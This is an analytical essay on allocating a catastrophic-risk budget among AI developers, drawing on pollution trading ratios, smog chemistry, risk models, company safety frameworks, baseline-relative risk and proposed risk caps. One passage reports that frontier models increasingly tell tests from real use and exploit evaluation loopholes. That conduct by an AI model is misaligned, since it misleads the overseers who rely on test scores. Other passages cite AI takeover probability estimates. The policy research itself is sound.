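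Permits for AI developers' computing power would need similar ratios. Suppose a block of computing power creates 4 units of risk at a careless developer and 1 unit at a careful one. If the careless developer buys one block's worth of permits from the careful one and uses it, total risk rises by 3 units. With a trading ratio, the careless developer would have to buy four blocks' worth of permits to use one more block, and total risk would stay the same.

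Muller and Mendelsohn found that changing the value they placed on a life greatly changed the harm per ton but barely changed the ratios between sources, because the harm from every source rose or fell together. This is encouraging for such a scheme. If a regulator underestimated every developer's hazard by a factor of three, its trading ratios would still be correct. The allocation would be the best one for the risk society was actually taking, but that risk would be three times the cap.

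In the cases that Muller and Mendelsohn checked, each ton of pollution from a single source did almost the same harm, from the first ton to the ten-thousandth, because one source adds so little to the pollution in any one place. A regulator could therefore set a trading ratio once and apply it to trades of any size. But an AI developer's next block of computing power might be much more dangerous than its last, so the regulator might have to recalculate the ratio for every major trade.

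### When cutting one pollutant makes more smog

Ground-level ozone, a main ingredient of smog, forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides, which come from burning fuel, and volatile organic compounds such as petrol vapour. Cars and factories emit very little ozone directly.

Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom, which joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone. The nitric oxide can then destroy an ozone molecule and turn back into nitrogen dioxide, so these reactions alone don't build up much ozone. Ozone accumulates when organic compounds are present because, as they break down, they help turn nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone.

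Cutting nitrogen oxides reduces ozone where they are scarce, as they often are in the countryside. But a city centre may have so much nitric oxide that it destroys much of the ozone. The surplus nitrogen dioxide also removes the highly reactive molecules that start the breakdown of organic compounds. A small cut in nitrogen oxides weakens both effects, so ozone rises. Ozone falls only if the cut is much larger.

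A simple formula shows the problem. Suppose that, with organic compounds unchanged, the amount of ozone is n × (20 − n), where n is the amount of nitrogen oxides. The numbers are invented, but the curve has the right general shape:

| Nitrogen oxides | Ozone |
|---|---|
| 18 | 36 |
| 16 (today) | 64 |
| 14 | 84 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 84 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 36 |

Cutting nitrogen oxides from 16 to 14 makes the smog worse. The city needs to remove more than three-quarters of them before ozone falls below today's level. A regulator who tried small cuts and kept only those that worked would stop long before that point. If ozone were the only concern, the marginal test would even support more nitrogen oxides, since raising them to 18 would reduce ozone to 36.

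Small cuts in organic compounds would reduce ozone from the start, so a cautious regulator might concentrate on those. That plan could be good, but the regulator can't know whether a deep cut in nitrogen oxides would be cheaper without comparing the two complete plans. Wind complicates the comparison, because nitrogen oxides that suppress ozone in the city can create it in the countryside downwind. *The policy implications of non-convex environmental damages* (Repetto, 1987) uses smog control as a case study.

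The same chemistry causes trouble for trading ratios. In Muller and Mendelsohn's estimates, another ton of nitrogen oxides does negative harm in many urban counties. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a comment on the paper of the same name, showed that some trades could then increase emissions by both the buyer and the seller. A trade leaves total harm unchanged if

(harm per ton at plant 1 × change in its emissions) + (harm per ton at plant 2 × change in its emissions) = 0.

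If the harm per ton is positive at one plant and negative at the other, a trade that keeps total harm constant must move both plants' emissions in the same direction. Suppose each extra ton reduces harm by $200 at a city plant and adds $100 of harm at a rural one. The city plant could then emit one more ton and the rural plant two more, and on paper total harm would not change. Repeating the trade would use up both plants' room to increase emissions and leave the city further from the deep cut that might serve it best.

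Fraas and Lutter concluded that the estimates of harm were not ready for use in regulation. They also warned that uncertain estimates would encourage lobbying and expensive lawsuits. AI companies would have similar reasons to fight over a ratio that determined how many permits they needed.

Monitoring rival AI developers could resemble cutting nitrogen oxides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a partial improvement in monitoring can make things worse where a larger one would help. A regulator that judged transparency by the effects of a small first step might abandon it just before it began to work.

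### From frequent harms to a rare one

Air pollution makes many people ill every year, so researchers can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. Monitors can show within a few summers whether a smog policy is working. Economists could compare the market price of sulphur dioxide permits with the estimated harm to show that the cap was too loose. People still made mistakes, but they could find them and had time to correct them.

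A society might get no such feedback on catastrophic AI risk. Suppose it sets a budget of 10 units of risk for a decade but takes 50 because it has misjudged how dangerous its developers are. It still has a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that decade, compared with 99% if it had kept to the budget. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help it tell whether it had kept to the budget, and would help even less in comparing developers, each of which creates only part of the total risk.

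Even with better data, experts can disagree widely. The two estimates for glass plants differed by a factor of 22. If a regulator underestimated hazard by that much, a budget of 10 units would really be about 220 units, or a 20% chance of catastrophe. Analysts have often neglected such uncertainty. In work with Graham, Vaupel (1981) found that only seven of 24 cost-benefit studies of life-saving programmes tested how much their results depended on their assumptions, although the estimates of risk were often even less certain than the value of a life.

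Trading ratios between AI developers would therefore rest largely on models and expert judgement. Tengs and Graham also relied on experts, and their critics never saw the adoption rates and so could not check them. A regulator could at least publish the estimates behind each ratio, with their uncertainty, and hold back part of the budget in case the estimates are wrong. The reserve would have to be in place before any catastrophe, since there may be no chance to tighten the cap afterwards.

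The record is a better guide to smaller AI harms, such as fraud or minor cyberattacks, if they have their own budget. These happen often enough for regulators to compare developers and revise the ratios. But a developer whose models cause little fraud could still be the most likely to lose control of a much more powerful system, so ratios based on frequent harms may be badly wrong for catastrophes.

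## Measuring and dividing AI risk today

A regulator dividing a risk budget by the equimarginal rule would need to know how much risk and benefit each AI developer would add by doing slightly more. Nobody seems to have published a curve of either the risk or the benefit for a real developer. Researchers have a way to estimate points on the risk curve, but companies and governments mostly limit AI risk without using it.

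### From a test score to a probability

AI companies usually decide what safeguards a model needs by testing its abilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that this approach treats capability as a stand-in for risk and often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are. If a model solves 60% of the problems in a hacking test, that score doesn't measure how likely the model is to cause harm.

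A *risk model* connects the score to the harm. Its builders pick a scenario, such as criminals using AI to write ransomware and convincing emails, and break it into steps. They estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI, and choose a test that indicates how much an AI model would help. They then estimate how likely each step is to succeed with an AI model that has a given score, and combine these estimates into a total. Ziosi and colleagues describe work from 2025 that applied this approach to nine cybersecurity risk models. Where past data are scarce, experts may have to supply the probabilities.

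Suppose ten groups a year try to attack a power grid, and a catastrophe requires three steps. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | No AI | Model scoring 60% | Model scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then taking control | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then causing a catastrophe | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly risk from ten attempts | 2 units | 8 units | 15 units |

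The weaker model adds 6 units of risk a year. Raising its score from 60% to 80% adds another 7, or 0.35 units per percentage point. Applying the equimarginal rule requires a slope like this one. If the same improvement brought 70 points of benefit, the marginal benefit would be 10 points per unit of risk.

The method can produce a slope whenever experts answer for more than one score, but the slope may be very uncertain. If each of the three probabilities for the weaker model could be half or twice the estimate, its total could be anywhere from 1 to 64 units. Slopes are even more uncertain, because they depend on the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the totals of 8 and 15 units could each be wrong by a factor of two, independently of each other, the difference could be anywhere from −8.5 to 26 units, and the regulator couldn't be sure that the model that was better at hacking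 was more dangerous.

Some errors cancel out in a comparison of two developers' cyber risks. If 20 groups attack instead of ten, every total doubles, but the ratio between the developers stays the same. The error doesn't cancel if one developer's main danger is cyberattacks and the other's is losing control of its own systems. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, so experts would have to guess at most of the steps. The test scores may also be too low. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

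The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies estimate risk either as a probability or as a category such as "moderate" or "critical". Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, so a company that reports only "moderate" may be more honest than one that gives a number. But nobody can add up three moderate risks or calculate what share of a risk budget they use.

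### Estimates for the whole industry

The broadest estimates of catastrophic risk cover the whole industry. The AI Futures Project gave illustrative figures of a 75% chance of an AI takeover in a full-speed race and around 40% with domestic regulation. It has proposed an international agreement called Plan A, which would slow AI development and make it more transparent. According to the forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A.

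The three figures are 1,386, 511 and 163 units of risk. They are rough judgements and don't all describe the same event, so they don't form a curve of risk against caution. Plan A does give a range of 5–20%, but that is for the chance that something like the plan happens at all. The figures also compare whole policies, so they don't measure the benefit of accepting one more unit of risk.

Gan's scenario comes closer to giving a slope, because it shows how many units of risk another month of delay would remove. But its slopes depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement of 75%, and are no more reliable than that. The scenario also assumes three identical developers, so a regulator can't use the slopes to choose between developers that differ.

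Benefit estimates are vaguer still. The same forum post suggests that freezing AI at today's capabilities would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. In the Plan A scenario, where development continues, the economy grows by about 85% around 2032–33. These are weak evidence that a freeze would bring an enormous benefit and continued development a much larger one, because the first is a comparison with the internet and the second is a growth rate in a fictional future. Neither measures how much of the benefit depends on any one company.

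Companies don't fill this gap. Ziosi and colleagues mention that Meta's safety framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that Anthropic's weighs risks against benefits when setting deployment standards. They think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI because uncertainty is high and many harms and public benefits are hard to quantify. This seems a good reason not to trust a precise ratio of benefit to risk, but a weaker reason to ignore benefits, since errors about them did little harm in the earlier worked example. A rough ranking of uses might be good enough if risk estimates were better.

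### Budgets for data, hardware and models

*CENTRY* is unusual in having explicit risk budgets, one each for an AI system's data, hardware and models. A monitoring program tracks the system's inputs and actions, infers which component is probably responsible for unexpected behaviour, and can restrict that component's use.

The paper contains two tests of whether a system is within budget. Suppose the budgets are 4 for data, 3 for hardware and 3 for models, and the actual risks are 2, 3 and 4. The system passes the overall test, because its total risk of 9 is below the total budget of 10. It fails the stricter test, because the model risk exceeds its own budget of 3. The equimarginal principle would favour the overall test, which allows risk to shift to where it brings the most benefit. The stricter test makes sense if the regulator doubts that a low data risk makes up for a high model risk.

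There is reason to doubt the three-way split, because the danger comes from the combination. A dangerous model with no computers to run on can't harm anyone, and neither can a data centre that runs nothing. The paper acknowledges this and presents the split as a practical approximation. It also allows for adding factors that the split leaves out and that may account for most catastrophic risk: the setting in which people use the system, human oversight, external tools and interactions among several AI systems.

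*CENTRY* also measures expected harm, not the probability of a catastrophe. By that measure, a system certain to kill 100 people uses as much of the budget as one with a 0.01% chance of killing a million. A system that causes many small accidents could therefore use up the budget while one with a small chance of disaster stayed within it.

The inference depends on records that link past behaviour to its causes, such as experiments, audits and incident investigations. There could be many such records for everyday failures, but not for catastrophes. The paper counts the cost of each restriction, which partly captures lost benefits. But its basic budget equations leave out benefits, so they can't determine whether a budget of 4, 3 and 3 is better than one of 2, 4 and 4.

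### Company limits without a total

If companies stated how much risk they would accept, a regulator could at least add up the figures. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for such statements in twelve companies' safety frameworks. They scored each on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

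Meta scored 22% on defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Most companies describe outcomes they want to avoid, sometimes with numbers, but none combines a severity with an acceptable probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figure for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Even if both companies added a probability, their limits would refer to different events, so the regulator couldn't add them together. xAI also set no tolerance for loss of control, and Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its misalignment thresholds.

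The companies' frameworks also set no measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Without such a target, a regulator can't tell how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

These scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote both papers, so companies lose marks for lacking the kind of risk tolerance those researchers recommend. Stelling and colleagues also judged only what companies promise in their documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect.

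Some of the documents have changed since the scoring ended. Anthropic, for example, published a new version of its policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute graded companies again in July 2026, using a different method that covers much more than frameworks. Anthropic still came first overall, but OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. No one seems to have scored risk tolerance again on the scale that Stelling and colleagues used, so it is hard to say whether that gap has narrowed.

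### Risk compared with what?

Many companies ask how much risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. They call this "marginal risk", but it is the whole difference in risk between having the model and not having it, not the risk of one more unit of activity. *Baseline-relative risk* is a clearer name.

How much a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. In the power grid example, the model that scores 80% adds 13 units compared with a world without AI, but only 7 compared with the model that scores 60%. It may add almost nothing if a rival already sells an equally capable model.

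Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider baselines generally sensible in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, because catastrophes are too rare to measure a model's absolute risk well. Baselines also help regulators avoid wasting effort. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the heaviest testing for freely downloadable models that surpass the best closed ones, and suggests lighter checks for models well below the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes company frameworks as most useful where a new model is more than a substitute for existing tools.

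Williams and colleagues are more worried about using competitors as the baseline. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did this to some degree as of October 2025. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. By 2025 the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then also press for regulation. OpenAI had a comparable clause, but promised to announce any change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

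To use such a clause properly, a company has to show that its rival's model is as dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't raise the total risk much. But companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it hadn't yet established whether the model needed them.

Whether the total stays the same also depends on the type of danger. An attacker who needs only one unguarded model gains little from a second, although attackers may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Accidents increase with the number of people using unsafe models.

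*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how shifting baselines can make every model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose companies ignore any increase of less than one unit of annual risk over the most dangerous model already available. If five companies each release four models in a year, and each release adds half a unit, annual risk will rise by 10 units, but nobody will have reported an increase of more than half a unit. Comparing each model with a fixed 2023 baseline would show the full increase.

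European transport regulators avoid this problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one, so their relative standard can only get stricter. A company that compares itself with its least careful competitor instead has an incentive to loosen its standard.

### Three developers at 80%

An extreme example shows why the baseline matters for dividing a budget. Suppose there are three developers, and each has an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe:

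| Number of developers | Probability of catastrophe | Added by the last one | Units of risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 points | 1,609 | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 16 points | 3,219 | 4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 4,828 | 0.8% |

If one of the three developers stops, the probability falls from 99.2% to 96%, so each can argue that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. Those three shares add up to 9.6 points, which leaves nobody responsible for the other 89.6.

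Measuring risk as cumulative hazard removes this illusion. Each developer adds 1,609 units, a third of the total, regardless of order. If one stops, the chance of survival is five times as high. Assuming that the three developers produce equal benefits and that a catastrophe would destroy all of those benefits, the expected benefit more than triples despite the loss of one developer's contribution. The problem hardly arises when risks are small. With three risks of 1%, removing one developer lowers the total from 2.97% to 1.99%, a reduction of almost exactly a third.

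But measuring risk by hazard doesn't settle every case. Suppose instead the first superhuman AI determines everyone's fate. Each developer has an 80% chance of being able to build one, and whichever comes first has a 10% chance of making it safe. The probability of catastrophe is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third adds only 238 units of hazard, compared with 1,273 for a developer on its own. This overlap is real, because the third developer matters only if the other two fail to build the AI.

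The best argument for judging developers by the difference they make is that this method correctly predicts what happens if one of them stops and nothing else changes. A company that cares about safety needs to know this before it stops developing AI. If stopping would hardly change the danger, the company might do more good by continuing and doing safety research.

But all three developers can reason in the same way, and then all three go ahead. A regulator can stop more than one of them, so it should compare whole allocations, including the one in which nobody goes ahead. The assumption that nothing else changes is also doubtful. In Gan's scenario, a third competitor makes the other two hurry, and judging the third developer only by its own hazard would miss this effect.

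A regulator who uses this comparison for risk should use it for benefits too. If two rival models already do everything a company's model does, the company's customers would lose little without it. A developer shouldn't get credit for all the good its model does if it is held responsible only for the risk the model adds to that of rival models.

### Capping each company's risk

The AI Futures Project's proposals of August 2026 include a direct cap on risk. The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI, most of which control something easier to measure:

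- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for openly published safety work (perhaps 25%);
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, for example ones that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

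The project considers the risk cap the best of these if the government carries it out well. A company gains nothing by choosing a safer method under a limit on computing power. With a risk cap, it might adopt AI algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because they would leave more of its allowed risk for other activities. It could also move faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety.

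If the limit applies to each company separately, it doesn't cap society's total risk. Three companies that each create a 1% risk a month would together create a 30% risk over a year, and a fourth would raise that to 38%. Every company would also get the same allowance, whether it was curing diseases or making videos. Each could divide its allowance among its projects, but would presumably do so according to profit.

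The cap would depend on assessors' partly subjective estimates, which the project warns makes it vulnerable to malicious or incompetent governments. Assessors could also be biased. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the audit's scope and could sometimes block bad results. If companies could choose their assessors, those who gave the lowest risk estimates would probably get the most work. Public funding and rotating assignments might reduce this pressure, but they wouldn't make the estimates accurate.

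Koessler and colleagues were more cautious in 2024 about using risk estimates directly. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions. Risk thresholds are better founded because they concern what people care about, but capabilities are easier to test. In the power grid example, a company that would accept at most 8 units of risk a year would set its capability threshold at a score of 60%. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. The two proposals are compatible, since the AI Futures Project also puts its simpler options first and expects the risk cap to need more preparation.

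The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less demanding. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and include no risk cap to divide, and Gan's model predicts that they won't slow the race. They could still help prepare for a risk cap, which would need auditors who already know how the companies work.

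None of these three proposals weighs benefits when dividing risk among developers. Koessler and colleagues weigh benefits against harms when setting the overall threshold, which determines the size of the budget. The AI Futures Project mentions the benefits of having capable AI sooner, but doesn't give a larger allowance to companies that would provide more of those benefits. Campos and colleagues consider benefits, but only within a single developer's budget and without a formula.

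According to the forum post, countries under Plan A would limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits for computing power. The permits would tend to go to whoever valued computing power most, which might be a rough substitute for measuring benefits. But without trading ratios, the market would not reflect how dangerous each project was.
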